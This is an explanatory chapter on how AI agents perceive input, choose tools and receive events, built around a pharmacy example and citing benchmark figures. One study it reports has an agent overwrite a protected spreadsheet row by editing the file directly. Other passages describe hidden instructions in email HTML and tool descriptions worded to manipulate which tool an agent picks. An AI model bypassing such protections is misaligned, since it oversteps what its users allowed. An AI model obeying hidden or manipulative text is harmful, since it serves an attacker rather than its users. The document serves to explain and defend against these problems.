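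A higher partial score doesn't guarantee more completed tasks. When the benchmark's developers gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 more room to reason, its partial score rose from 33.9% to 41.5%, but its full completion rate fell from 9.3% to 8.3%, a difference of one task.

Agents already do well on the older, shorter tasks. Claude Fable 5 completed 86.0% of them without an accessibility tree, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026). The same model completed 36.1% of the tasks in the August release of OSWorld 2.0, with a partial score of 72.9%, according to Anthropic's table. *OSWorld 2.0* attributes most failures to lost information, so trouble finding and clicking buttons can't explain most of the drop. Agents forgot constraints from the instructions, overlooked messages that arrived during the task or guessed when they should have asked the user. In the expense task, an agent read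 exact amounts early on but lost them before it filled in the form. In a purchasing task, a chat message changed the rules while the agent was busy with another request, and the agent kept following the old rules.

Agents still have trouble with perception on some short tasks. Of the tasks a person can finish within half an hour, only 11.1% were easy for the agents tested in June, and the difficulty came mostly from moving screens and from checking edited images or video. But only six of the benchmark's 108 tasks involve a continuously changing screen, and ten involve messages that arrive midway, so it is a poor measure of how often such problems would occur in an office.

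The choice of representation also affected the results. GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, files and programming interfaces, while Claude Opus 4.7 divided its effort about evenly between those and the visible screen. In the purchasing task, GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet file directly and overwrote a protected row. Opus 4.7 left the spreadsheet's structure intact but missed one of the approvals. Editing the file directly is often faster, but a person using the spreadsheet program would probably have seen a warning about the protected row.

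### Sensors

A language model can't take a voltage as input, so a sensor's signal must first be converted into text. In the pharmacy's refrigerator, a probe's electrical resistance changes with temperature, and a small circuit turns the resistance into a number such as 5.2 °C. Software then calculates *features* from many readings, such as the highest value in an hour, and may assign a label such as "too warm". Finally, the host puts the result into a sentence for the model. Images and sound can be handled similarly, with one program producing a caption or transcript and the language model receiving only that text.

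If the probe takes one reading a second, it produces 86,400 readings a day. At 15 tokens for each timestamped line, that is about 1.3 million tokens a day, nearly all of them for normal refrigerator temperatures. Software therefore has to apply a threshold to the readings or summarize them before they reach the model. For example, the sensor's software could start a run only after 600 consecutive readings (ten minutes) above 8 °C. It could also write one line per hour, so that the model receives 24 lines a day.

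The choice of features determines which faults remain visible. If the refrigerator spends fifty minutes of an hour at 5 °C and ten minutes at 11 °C, the average is 6 °C, which looks perfectly normal. The maximum, 11 °C, reveals the problem, but a single faulty reading could produce the same maximum. Counting the minutes above 8 °C separates the two cases. A useful hourly line might be:

```
02:00–03:00  min 5.0  max 11.0  minutes above 8 °C: 10  readings: 3600 of 3600
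```

The last item, a count of fresh readings, helps detect a loose probe. If the probe comes loose and the software keeps repeating the last value, the refrigerator will appear to stay at 5 °C all night, but the count will drop to zero. Even a working probe measures only the spot where it hangs, and the air near the door warms faster than the vaccine in its vials. The full log should stay on disk, where the agent can query it with a program like the one in the previous section. Whether ten warm minutes justify waking the pharmacist is a separate decision.

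### ProAgent: cheap sensors that switch on expensive ones

A thermometer can run continuously because it costs almost nothing. A camera on a pair of glasses drains the battery, and every picture needs a model to interpret it. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *ProAgent*, built an assistant around this difference in cost. It runs on smart glasses, a phone and a nearby computer, and offers help without a request, such as bus times when the wearer approaches a stop. Its sensors reach the model in different ways:

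| Sensor | Conversion | What the conversion loses |
|---|---|---|
| GPS | A map service turns coordinates into nearby places, such as a bus stop | Whether the wearer means to go there |
| Motion sensor | Software labels the wearer as moving or still | The difference between strolling and rushing |
| Microphone | Software detects conversation and transcribes it | Tone of voice and most background sounds |
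| Camera | The model receives the picture itself | Everything between two pictures |

Several earlier systems used one model to caption the image and another to reason about the caption. In ProAgent, a single model receives the image and the text from the other sensors, so a detail that a caption would omit can still affect the decision. The model, a version of Qwen3-VL with 4 billion parameters, also writes a short description of the scene before it decides whether to help. In tests, that step improved the decision's accuracy by 3.6%.

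The motion, location and sound sensors are always on. The camera normally takes a picture every 60 seconds and switches to every 5 seconds when the wearer moves or comes near a place such as a shop or station. That is 60 pictures an hour at the slow rate and 720 at the fast one, compared with 3,600 for a camera that takes one every second. If the model infers from a picture that the wearer may need help, it keeps the camera at the fast rate. Otherwise, it returns the camera to the slow one. Walking would keep setting off the motion cue, so the software ignores repeats of the same cue for 20 seconds.

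Yang and colleagues chose these rates after an experiment with fixed intervals. Longer intervals made little difference while people stayed in one place, but missed important moments when people moved around.

For the main test, 20 volunteers in five cities recorded 92 hours of daily life with a phone and either smart glasses or a chest camera. Afterwards they watched their recordings and marked the periods when they would have welcomed help. A suggestion counted as correct if it fell within one of these periods. For comparison, the researchers adapted five other designs, using models of the same size.

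ProAgent's timing was up to 27.7% more accurate than that of the five competing designs. It made up to 20.5% fewer unnecessary suggestions and missed up to 9.2% fewer opportunities. These figures are the largest gaps with any of the five, so its advantage over the best competitor was smaller. ProAgent also took and processed 14% fewer pictures than the most economical design. Most of the benefit of its sampling method came from the model's adjustments. Removing them reduced F1, a measure that combines missed and unnecessary suggestions, by 21.2%, while removing the motion and location cues reduced it by 3.1%.

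The periods volunteers marked averaged 2.8 minutes, and ProAgent needed about 4.5 seconds to process a picture. Even at the slow rate, an average-length period contains at least two pictures. Warning a cyclist about a car would require a very different design.

The same 20 volunteers rated the suggestions, and 85% said they would use the system. They were all students or university researchers, with an average age of 24, and they judged suggestions based on recorded data, so this is only weak evidence about how people would feel after a month of interruptions. Blurred and obstructed pictures caused errors in both directions. Battery life is also a problem, since the prototype needed external battery packs for long sessions.

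ProAgent's arrangement would work in the pharmacy with less effort. The thermometer can run all the time, and a camera facing the refrigerator could be set to take a picture only after the temperature rises. The picture might show that somebody left the door open, which the temperature alone could not show.

### Fitting everything into the context

The converted material is still far more than the context can hold or a model can use well. The host can retrieve a selection, truncate long items or summarise them.

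Many retrieval systems turn each document into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and do the same with the current question. They then pick the documents whose embeddings are closest to the question's. This can find a message about a "late shipment" when the question mentions a "delayed delivery". But closeness in meaning doesn't indicate which message is newer. If one email promises a vaccine delivery on Tuesday and a later one corrects it to Thursday, both are about equally close to the question of when the vaccine will arrive, and a system that retrieves only one may pick the outdated one. Sorting the results by date helps.

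Selecting input can improve accuracy as well as save tokens. ProAgent stores statements about its user, such as "I am price-sensitive", and Yang and colleagues found that its decisions got worse as they added statements irrelevant to the situation. They used a small program to recognise objects in the picture, work out the type of scene and load only the statements for that scene. Compared with loading every statement, this made that part of the input 6.5 times shorter and raised timing accuracy by up to 13.9%. If the program guesses the scene wrong, however, it loads the wrong statements.

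*Truncation* keeps a fixed amount of the input and discards the rest. It is predictable and takes little computation, but it selects text by position, regardless of importance. Keeping the first 2,000 words of a supplier contract would probably preserve the names of the parties but lose the clause on late deliveries. Keeping only the most recent part of a long conversation can delete the user's original instructions. The host should at least insert a note such as "text cut here, 14 pages remain" so that the model can request more.

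A *summary* preserves the gist but can remove the details that make a fact usable. Suppose the supplier writes on Monday 5 October that it expects to deliver the vaccine on Thursday, and the host later summarises the conversation as "Vaccine arrives Thursday." The expectation has become a certainty. The date has gone, so an agent that reads the summary a week later may expect the vaccine on 15 October instead of 8 October. The source has gone as well. A message from a stranger would have produced exactly the same sentence, and the model could no longer treat the two differently. A longer version avoids all three losses:

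```
Supplier email m-2304, 5 Oct: delivery expected Thu 8 Oct, not confirmed
```

The agent can use the message number to reopen the original email. This matters most in long runs, where the host summarises material that already contains earlier summaries. If the first summary omits a date, all later ones will too, unless something sends the agent back to the email. *OSWorld 2.0* reports a similar loss when agents kept early findings only in their compressed reasoning. As a simple precaution, the agent can write exact amounts and their sources to a file as soon as it finds them, but it still has to read the file before it submits anything.

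### What a person sees and what the model receives

The pharmacist and the model can get different content from the same email. The sender writes the plain-text and HTML versions separately, and nothing forces them to match. If the connector passes on the plain text while the mail program displays the HTML, the model could receive last week's delivery date and the pharmacist this week's. HTML can also contain white text on a white background or text too small to read, and a connector that strips the formatting makes it look like any other text. Much of this hidden text is harmless, such as the line that marketing emails often include only for the inbox preview and the invisible labels that websites add for screen readers. Attackers use the same techniques to hide instructions from people.

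Just as often, a person sees something the agent doesn't. If a supplier announces a price rise in an image, a person can read it, but a text-only connector gives the model only the filename, "image001.png". On a website, the pharmacist may be logged in and see the pharmacy's contract prices, while the agent's separate browser gets the public ones. Some sites also send different pages to automated visitors, or block them.

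A screenshot comes closest to what a person sees, but it shows only one screen at one moment. It also omits the address behind a link, which a person can check by hovering over the link. Comparing a screenshot with the page source can reveal text that appears in only one of them, but ordinary pages contain so many harmless differences of this kind that flagging each one would be useless.

These gaps make the agent's reports harder to check. If the agent reports that the supplier has cancelled the order, but the pharmacist opens the email and finds no cancellation, the model may have invented it or may have received text that the mail program doesn't display. To find out which, the pharmacist needs an exact copy of what the host put in the context. The host has to save that copy during the run, because the web page or inbox may change afterwards.

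## How an agent chooses among tools

The model in the pharmacy's agent chooses a tool based on its name, description and list of arguments. It never receives the tool's code, so a tool that works perfectly may go unused if it is badly described.

### From a request to a call

On Monday 5 October, the pharmacist writes, "Warn Wednesday's clinic patients that the vaccine may be late." The host application has loaded tools for reading mail, drafting mail, listing calendar entries and checking the refrigerator's temperature. The model chooses among them as it generates its output, one token at a time, with no separate program comparing the request with each tool's description. Everything in the context affects which token is likely to come next, and training has made a tool's name more likely when its description fits what the task needs at that point. Here the model should start with `list_events`,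 because it has to find out who the patients are before it can write to them.

The model then fills in the arguments. It has to convert "Wednesday" to `2026-10-07`, which it can do only if the context includes today's date. The calendar returns eighteen bookings, and on its next turn the model can request all eighteen `create_draft` calls at once, because none depends on another's result. If the pharmacist had only asked how to spell "influenza", the model should have answered without calling a tool. Most model providers let the host force or forbid a tool call, but hosts usually leave the decision to the model.

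### Four kinds of error

| Error | Example | What the pharmacist would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool | The agent adds a calendar reminder when it should draft emails | There are no drafts to approve |
| Wrong arguments | It lists the bookings for 14 October instead of 7 October | The drafts look fine but go to the wrong patients |
| Needless call | It searches the mailbox to find out how to spell "influenza" | The answer takes longer |
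| Missing call | It replies that no patients are affected, without opening the calendar | Nothing, until Wednesday |

The host's schema check would pass every call in these examples. Missing calls are the hardest to spot, because the model writes a fluent answer and no error message appears. Needless calls mostly waste time and tokens, though a needless web search also sends the search terms to an outside company.

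Agents often ignore tools that would help them. In *CodeCompass*, a 2026 study, a coding agent had a tool that maps how a program's files depend on one another, but didn't use it in 51 of 88 trials. The average score was 99.5% in trials where the agent used the tool and 80.2% where it didn't, but the agent used it more on some kinds of task than on others, so the difference can't be attributed entirely to the tool. *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026) offered tools to two models that operate a computer through its screen. The tools could have helped with 230 of the 309 tasks, but neither model used them on more than 55. One of the models also made 97 calls to tools that didn't exist, all within two tasks.

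### Benchmarks of tool use

In *MCP-Atlas*, Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on 1,000 tasks written by human experts, using 220 tools on 36 real MCP servers. In a typical task, the model must find which of four technology companies had the lowest share price at its stock market debut, and how far below the highest it was. For each task the model gets 15 tools on average and needs about four of them. The rest are distractors from similar categories, and no tool is named in the request. A language model then compares the final answer with a list of facts, giving each fact 1, 0.5 or 0 points. The model passes the task if the average is at least 0.75, so an answer can pass with one fact in four wrong.

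Scale AI, which created the benchmark, keeps a leaderboard of results. Muse Spark 1.1 leads with 88.1%, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 87.2% and Claude Opus 5 with 85.8%. Each score has a margin of error of about two points either way, so the order of the three is uncertain. The best open-weight models are close behind, with GLM-5.3 at 84.2%. The leaderboard doesn't include GPT-6 Astra.

Bandi and colleagues also used software to assign a main cause to each of about 6,900 failures by the 20 models in their paper. The table shows some of the causes as percentages of each model's failures:

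| Model | Wrong tool | Malformed arguments | No tool used | Stopped too early | Misused the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 Pro | 6.6 | 3.9 | 40.1 | 17.2 | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10.0 | 6.1 | 3.0 | 41.4 | 11.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.0 | 11.6 | 13.0 | 3.6 | 19.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.7 | 9.0 | 4.4 | 36.3 | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.7 | 11.8 | 9.1 | 3.8 | 25.0 |
| All 20 models | 9.0 | 6.9 | 10.5 | 18.7 | 12.0 |

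About 3% of the 20,000 attempts failed mainly because the model chose the wrong tool, and about 4% because it called none. In most failures, the model mishandled the tools' results or misunderstood the task. The newer OpenAI and Anthropic models in the table picked the wrong tool less often than their predecessors but skipped tools more often. GPT-5.5 failed about 3% of all tasks without calling a tool, compared with 1% for GPT-5.4.

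MCP-Atlas has no category for needless calls, because it grades only the final answer. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) describe in a paper of the same name, does test for them, with requests that none of the available tools can serve. According to LLM Reference's *BFCL*, a page that tracks the scores, the current version combines five parts:

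Overall = 0.4 × agentic tasks + 0.3 × conversations of several turns + 0.1 × live + 0.1 × non-live + 0.1 × irrelevance

The agentic tasks involve web search and memory. The "live" and "non-live" tasks are single requests, and users contributed the functions for the live ones. The "irrelevance" tasks test whether a model makes needless calls. A model that always called a tool would lose only ten points, so a model with a good overall score could still make needless calls. The highest score the page lists is 77.5, recorded in April 2026.

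Fifteen tools per task is also far fewer than many companies connect. *LiveMCPBench* (2025) comes closer, with 95 tasks and a collection of 527 tools from 70 servers. Its developers started from 5,588 server configurations and removed those that needed private access keys, which probably excluded most services like a business mailbox.

### Why large catalogues hurt

Suppose the pharmacy joins a chain, and the chain's IT department connects the agent to accounting, payroll, insurance claims and stock control. The agent now has 200 tools. If each definition takes 250 tokens, the definitions fill

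200 × 250 = 50,000 tokens

before the agent reads a single email. The host resends them with every call to the model. *Tool Attention Is All You Need* (2026) writes the total for K calls as

T = K × (τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τ_N)

where τᵢ is the length of the i-th definition and N is the number of tools. A run of 30 calls therefore processes 1.5 million tokens of definitions. The provider's discount for repeated text lowers the price, but the definitions still occupy the context.

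Real tool definitions vary greatly in length. In an example from Anthropic, the definitions of 58 tools from five servers take about 55,000 tokens, or nearly 950 each. Those of the 374 tools in *Cartograph* (2026), a system for finding tools, take 38,250 tokens, or about 100 each. A developer should therefore count the tokens rather than estimate them from the number of tools.

Long lists also make mistakes more likely, because they tend to contain more tools that resemble one another. Anthropic says the most common failures are choosing the wrong tool and passing the wrong arguments, especially when tools have similar names, such as `notification-send-user` and `notification-send-channel`. The pharmacy's agent would probably be confused more by a second mail connector than by fifty payroll tools. *HumanMCP* (2026), which tests models with realistic requests for 2,800 tools, reports that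 models built for speed and low cost do very well with short lists but get steadily worse as the lists grow.

### Retrieving tools by similarity

The host can avoid loading the whole catalogue by picking a few likely tools for each request, usually with the same embedding search that finds relevant documents. Software computes and stores an embedding of each tool's description in advance. When a request arrives, the software ranks the tools by how similar their embeddings are to the request's, and the host loads the definitions of the top k, often about five.

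The usual measure is cosine similarity. For a request q and a tool description d, each with n numbers, it is

cos(q, d) = (q₁d₁ + … + qₙdₙ) / (√(q₁² + … + qₙ²) × √(d₁² + … + dₙ²))

The result is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If the request "Tell the supplier we need twenty doses" is (3, 4) and the mail-drafting tool is (4, 3), their similarity is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. A calendar tool at (5, 0) scores 15 / 25 = 0.60, and a payroll tool at (4, −3) scores 0. With k = 2, the host loads the mail and calendar tools.

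The search itself is fast, taking under 100 milliseconds in every configuration that Mudunuri, Wan and colleagues tested in *Semantic Tool Discovery for Large Language Models* (2026). It also reduces token use. *Cartograph* loads five tools at a time and reports a 98.8% reduction, from 42,450 tokens per task to 475. The 42,450 includes a rough estimate of 4,200 tokens for reasoning about all the tools, but leaving that out hardly changes the percentage. It is harder to establish whether the five tools include the right one, and *Cartograph* tests this with only 49 queries, all written by its developers.

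A larger k makes it more likely that the right tool is on the list, but it also adds tokens and similar-looking tools. No reasonable k helps if the request doesn't resemble the tool's description. The supplier's email about a late delivery never mentioned a calendar. A host that picked tools by comparing them with that email would probably have loaded the mail and ordering tools but not the calendar, so the agent could not have found Wednesday's clinic.

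### Letting the model search

One solution is to search for a tool again when a new need arises. In *NTILC* (2026), the agent writes a short statement of what it wants to do, and the software looks for the tool closest to that statement. For example, the statement "Check whether any vaccinations are booked before Thursday" matches a calendar tool much more closely than the supplier's email does.

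Several commercial systems let the model decide when to look for tools by giving it a search tool. In Anthropic's version, the developer marks most tools as deferred, which keeps their definitions out of the context at first. The model starts with the search tool, which takes about 500 tokens, and a few tools it needs often. When it searches, the platform adds the full definitions of the three to five best matches. In Anthropic's example with more than 50 tools, this reduced the context from about 77,000 tokens to 8,700. In the company's internal tests with large tool catalogues, accuracy rose from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for Opus 4.5.

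OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* announced a similar feature, in which the model starts with a brief list of tools and fetches the full definitions it needs. OpenAI tested it on 250 MCP-Atlas tasks with all 36 servers connected. According to VentureBeat, total token use fell by 47% and accuracy stayed the same. The reduction looks smaller than Anthropic's partly because OpenAI counted all the tokens in a task, including tool results, which tool search doesn't shorten. Accuracy rose by 25 points for Opus 4 and about 9 for Opus 4.5 but didn't change for GPT-5.4, so newer models may be better at choosing accurately from long lists of tools. But the companies used different tests, and three results, all reported by the companies selling the models, aren't enough to confirm this.

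*Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, describes how some of them search for tools. Codex uses BM25, a formula that ranks tools by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. Hermes loads all the tool definitions unless they would fill more than 10% of the context window, in which case it replaces them with three tools for searching, describing and calling the others. In a 200,000-token window the limit is 20,000 tokens, which the pharmacy chain's 50,000 tokens of definitions would exceed.

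Keyword search takes little compute, but it matches the words in a query rather than their meaning. In *HumanMCP*'s tests with more than 2,000 tools, search by meaning worked clearly better than either keyword search or putting the whole catalogue in the context.

Searching adds a step before each new tool, and *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) notes that these steps add up in work that needs many tools. The model also won't search without some indication that a suitable tool exists. Anthropic therefore recommends listing the available kinds of tool in the standing instructions and keeping the three to five most used tools loaded. It expects search to bring little benefit when there are fewer than ten tools, so the original pharmacy, with its mailbox, calendar, website and thermometer, could probably load them all.

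Where the search results are placed in the context also affects cost, because changing the tools at the start would lose the discount for repeated text. Anthropic's platform adds the definitions later in the context, so the start stays unchanged. *CacheRouter* (2026) also keeps the main model's tool definitions fixed, whatever the search returns.

### Catalogues with levels, and skills

A hierarchical catalogue sorts tools into groups, so the model reads only the definitions in the group it picks. The chain could sort its 200 tools into ten groups of twenty and give the model one line about each group. If a line takes 30 tokens, the model reads 300 tokens to pick a group and then 5,000 tokens of definitions, for a total of about a tenth of the original 50,000. *CacheRouter* cites AnyTool, a 2024 system, as an example of this approach. AnyTool also checks its results and searches again if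 they don't solve the task. The second search matters because the model can't see the tools in groups it hasn't opened. The tool for rescheduling a vaccination might be under "calendar" or "patients", and a model that opens the wrong group may conclude that the tool doesn't exist.

Many agents load *skills* in the same way. A skill is written instructions for a kind of task, sometimes with scripts or templates. OpenCode, one of the agents in *Harness Engineering*, puts only each skill's name and description in the context and loads the full text when the model requests it. The pharmacy could have a skill named `refrigerator-too-warm`, with the steps for setting vaccines aside and the manufacturers' telephone numbers. Its full text would take up space in the context only when the refrigerator fails.

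### How small errors add up

With retrieval, a step can fail in two places. If the search finds the right tool 90% of the time, and the model then chooses it correctly 95% of the time, the step succeeds with probability

0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855

or 85.5%. If a task needs four such steps and they are independent, the chance that all four succeed is

0.855⁴ ≈ 0.53

So two components that sound reliable produce an agent that fails nearly half of its four-step tasks, before counting any wrong arguments. A perfect model would raise the success rate only to 0.90⁴, or about 66%, because it can't choose a tool that the search failed to find. A second search helps more. If the model notices that a tool is missing and searches again in different words, with the same 90% chance of finding it, retrieval succeeds 99% of the time and the four-step task about 78% of the time.

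The steps are rarely independent. A vague description makes the search fail in the same way each time, so a second attempt may be no better than the first. But an agent that uses the mailbox four times in one task needs to find the mail tool only once. The calculation is most useful for deciding what to fix first.

### The effect of wording and position

An agent's choice among similar tools depends on how the tools are described as well as what they do. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave models two copies of the same tool, changed the description of one, and tested the copies in both orders. When they added "This function is actively maintained" to a description, GPT-4.1 used that copy correctly in 79.7% of cases and the original in 18.6%. A sentence calling the tool the most effective one and asking models to use it whenever possible produced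 a ratio of more than 7 to 1 in favor of the edited copy, both for GPT-4.1 and for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Combining several edits raised the ratio above 11 to 1. Adding a usage example, which helps a model make correct calls, had a much smaller effect, 1.13 to 1 for GPT-4.1 and 1.60 to 1 for Qwen. The models succeeded about equally often with either copy, so the new wording mostly moved calls from one copy to the other. An attacker can exploit this with a dishonest description.

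A tool's position affects whether an agent chooses it. Given two copies of a tool with identical descriptions, GPT-4.1 correctly used the first in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%. Qwen2.5-7B never used the second.

Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, looked for such preferences among real services. They assembled ten groups of five interchangeable tools, such as five weather services, and gave seven models 100 requests per group. They measured the bias as

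δ = ½ × (|P₁ − 1/K| + … + |P_K − 1/K|)

where K is the number of tools and Pᵢ is the share of calls that tool i receives. If one of five tools gets 60% of the calls and the others get 10% each, δ is ½ × (0.4 + 4 × 0.1) = 0.4, so 40% of the calls would have to move for an even split. The averages for individual tools ranged from 0.25 to 0.37, and those for position from 0.17 to 0.50. Position mattered most where the models had no strong favourite.

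The best predictor of how often a tool was chosen was how closely its description matched the request in meaning, but this and six other features together explained less than 40% of the variation. Training may explain some of the rest. When Blankenstein and colleagues trained a small model further on text about one rarely chosen service, that service's share of the calls rose from 0.6% to 12.8%.

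These models are now old, but the effects persist in newer ones. *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (Li, Qiao and Gao, 2026) tested five current models, including GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. When two tools for placing an order differed only in the name of the tool or its server, all five models picked the first one in at least 92% of trials. Descriptions that explained a tool's arguments or results tended to increase its use and never clearly reduced it.

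The names of the arguments had the largest effect. Li and colleagues found 169 tools called `send_email` in public MCP catalogues, with 78 different sets of arguments. In their tests, renaming an email tool's `to` argument as `recipient_id` reduced the tool's share of the calls to between 1% and 10%, while renaming it `receiver` left the share between 35% and 51%. This is probably because `recipient_id` suggests a customer number, and the requests contained email addresses. The drop disappeared when both tools had the same explanation of the argument. Blankenstein and colleagues had found that arguments mattered least, but they scrambled only the explanations of the arguments, not their names, so the two results are compatible.

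A functional difference between tools can override these habits. When a request asked for a copy to a second person and only one tool had a `cc` field, all five models chose that tool in every trial, even if it came second. But when that tool also used `recipient_id`, three of the models chose it in only 53% to 67% of trials. A poor field name can lead a model to pass over the only tool that can do the job. These tests used single requests, with the models' extended reasoning switched off or at a minimum, and no tool ran. An agent that reasoned for longer, or saw its first call fail, might do better.

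To remove the bias, Blankenstein and colleagues had a small model list the tools that could handle a request, and software then picked one at random. More than 99% of the tools on these lists were suitable, though the lists left out about 11% of the suitable ones. Picking at random spreads calls evenly among providers, but a user may not want that if one provider is slower or more expensive. Shuffling the tools before each request would only remove the advantage of being first, and it would conflict with the MCP specification's advice to keep tools in a fixed order. For a business like the pharmacy, the simplest solution is to connect only one tool for each job.

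## How events reach an agent

The pharmacy's agent could respond to the supplier's email only because the host application detected its arrival. Many services don't send notifications of changes unless someone sets them up. A web server normally sends a page only when a client requests it, so an agent that loaded the supplier's stock list at nine won't detect a change made at ten unless it loads the list again. Events Query, a proposal on the website of the IETF, which develops internet standards, would let programs request notifications from the page itself. It cites agents as a reason, because they often need to watch for the results of their earlier actions.

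### Ways to start a run

A run can start with a user's request or on a schedule, such as every weekday at eight. The host can also respond to events, which reach it in three ways. With *polling*, software checks a service at intervals for anything new. With a *push* connection, the host connects to the service once and stays connected, and the service sends events over that connection. With a *webhook*, the host registers a web address with the service, which sends a request to that address whenever an event occurs.

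| Method | Delay | Running cost | What an interruption loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's request | None, once the person asks | One run per request | Nothing, since the person can ask again |
| Schedule | Up to the whole interval | One run each time, even if nothing has happened | Any run due while the host is off |
| Polling | Up to the whole interval | Many small requests, most of them with empty replies | Nothing, if the service keeps its events and the host knows where it stopped |
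| Open connection | Usually under a second | A connection that both sides must maintain | Events sent during the break, unless the service can replay them |
| Webhook | Usually a few seconds | One request per event, plus a public web address | Events for which the service has stopped retrying |

If the host polls for email every five minutes, it makes 288 requests a day. When emails arrive at random times, the average delay is two and a half minutes and the longest is five. Polling every ten seconds cuts the average delay to five seconds but takes 8,640 requests a day, and many services limit how often a client may poll.

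Webhooks avoid the empty requests, but the service must be able to reach the host from the internet. A computer behind the pharmacy's router usually can't receive webhooks, but it can poll or open an outward connection. e2a, an email gateway for agents, therefore offers all three.

Open connections differ in whether a client can recover events it missed during a break. According to OpenCode's *Subscribe to events*, the coding agent's event stream has no replay, so a client misses whatever happens while it is disconnected. AT Protocol, which underlies the social network Bluesky, numbers events in increasing order, according to its *Event Stream* specification. A client that reconnects can resume from a number it specifies, as long as the server still has those events.

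Polling can be just as dependable if the service keeps a queue. *Poll-Based SET Delivery Using HTTP* (Backman, 2020) describes an internet standard for security notices in which the sender holds each notice until the receiver confirms it. The receiver confirms each notice in a later request, so a crash before then doesn't lose it. Many systems combine methods, for example using a webhook for speed and polling hourly for anything it missed.

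### Why software does the polling

An agent could poll its mailbox by calling the mailbox tool every five minutes, but each check would require at least one call to the model. If the standing instructions and tool descriptions take 4,000 tokens, the 288 daily checks use at least 1,152,000 tokens, even when no mail arrives. If ordinary software checks the mailbox instead and starts the model only when a new message arrives, twenty emails lead to twenty runs, whose first calls use 80,000 tokens in total. The software's own requests need very little computing.

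A software timer also checks more reliably than a model does, and the empty results never enter the model's context. The draft design for events in MCP takes the same approach. The agent requests a subscription once, and the client software then polls or renews it without calling the model. The model starts work only when an event arrives, and the host may first use a filter or a cheaper model to judge whether the event warrants a run.

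### Notifications in MCP's core

MCP already had a limited kind of notification before the events extension. Since the July revision, a client can send `subscriptions/listen` to open a stream on which the server reports changes to its tools, prompts or resources. These notifications indicate only that something has changed, according to Model Context Protocol's *subscriptions*, a reference page for Python developers. The client has to fetch the new version. If the refrigerator's log changes ten times before the client looks, the client can merge the ten notifications into one, because a single fetch returns the latest log.

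This works for a log but less well for a mailbox, where each message may need its own response. To handle ten new emails after one merged notification, the client must track which messages it has already seen and list the rest. According to Model Context Protocol, the stream also doesn't replay missed notifications, and the Python client doesn't reopen it automatically. When the server closes the stream deliberately, it sends a final response. If the connection ends without one, the client can treat this as a failure and reconnect.

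The Model Context Protocol (MCP) working group for tasks and events set out to add webhooks or something similar, with ordering guarantees that hold for every type of connection. Its charter names SEP-3415, a Specification Enhancement Proposal, as the specification for events. Developers use these proposals to change MCP.

### The status of MCP Events

Model Context Protocol's official list marks SEP-3415 as "Final". The listed date, 5 October 2026, is when the proposal was created, not when it was approved. The extension can still change after its proposal is final. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Extensions* explains that an accepted proposal normally moves an extension from the experimental stage to beta, where its maintainers can still make breaking changes. To become stable, the extension needs a second proposal and two independent implementations that work together, one for clients and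 one for servers. Extensions are off by default at every stage, so a developer has to turn this one on.

Two sources from before SEP-3415 describe the mechanism in more detail: a design sketch that the GitHub user pja-ant (2026) revised in April, and documentation from Smithery, a company that connects applications to MCP servers and has a preview of the webhook part. The final specification may use different names and rules.

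### Subscribing to the supplier's email

Suppose the pharmacy wants a run to start whenever the supplier sends an email. The host first calls `events/list`, and the mail server returns its event types. Each type includes the parameters a subscriber must provide and the format of the data it will receive. One type might be `email.received`, with a sender's address as a parameter.

The host then subscribes. With a webhook, the main fields of the request could be:

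```json
{
  "name": "email.received",
  "params": { "from": "orders@supplier.example" },
  "delivery": {
    "url": "https://agent.pharmacy.example/events",
    "secret": "a long random key"
  }
}
```

The mail server applies the `params` field as a filter before sending anything, so newsletters and patients' messages don't reach the host through this subscription. In Smithery's preview, the server identifies a subscription by the subscriber, the event name, the parameters and the delivery address. Watching a second supplier therefore takes a second subscription, but both can use the same delivery address.

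The server replies with a subscription number and a time called `refreshBefore`. The host has to repeat the request before then, or the subscription expires. When the supplier writes, the server sends an event such as:

```json
{
  "eventId": "evt-5107",
  "name": "email.received",
  "data": { "messageId": "m-2304", "from": "orders@supplier.example" },
  "cursor": "c-88213"
}
```

The event contains the message's number but not its text, so patient details stay out of the webhook's logs. The agent can fetch the text with `read_message`.

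The *cursor* marks a position in the server's sequence of events. The host saves it and, after an interruption, sends it back to get the events that followed. The draft also supports polling with `events/poll`. The first request has an empty cursor, and each later one contains the cursor from the previous reply. A host that uses an open connection calls `events/stream`.

The host should store the events before it saves the new cursor. If it saved the cursor first and crashed before storing the events, it would resume after them and lose them. If it stores the events first, a crash between the two steps makes the server send some events again, and the host can recognise these by `eventId` and discard them.

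A cursor helps only if the events are still stored somewhere. The April sketch notes that a client can resume this way when the system behind the server keeps its history. A mailbox normally does, but a simple thermometer may report only its current reading. Even stored events can expire. Linq's *Events and recovery*, the documentation of a messaging service, tells clients whose cursor is too old to reconnect without one and continue from the present. The pharmacy's host would then have to search the mailbox for the messages it missed. Smithery's preview doesn't support cursors and delivers only events that occur after the subscription starts.

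### Why webhooks are signed and expire

A webhook address is open to the internet, so anyone who discovers it can send a false event. To prevent this, the host and the mail server share the secret from the subscription request. Smithery's preview follows Standard Webhooks, a common convention in which the server calculates

signature = HMAC(secret, message ID + "." + timestamp + "." + body)

HMAC calculates a short code from a key and a message. The host repeats the calculation and accepts the event only if the codes match. It must use the body exactly as it arrived, because even an extra space produces a different code. The timestamp lets the host reject an old request that somebody has recorded and sent again, so when the server retries a failed delivery, it must sign the request again with the current time.

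The host can replace the secret when it renews the subscription. For a short period, the server can sign with both the old and new secrets, so that events already on their way don't fail the check.

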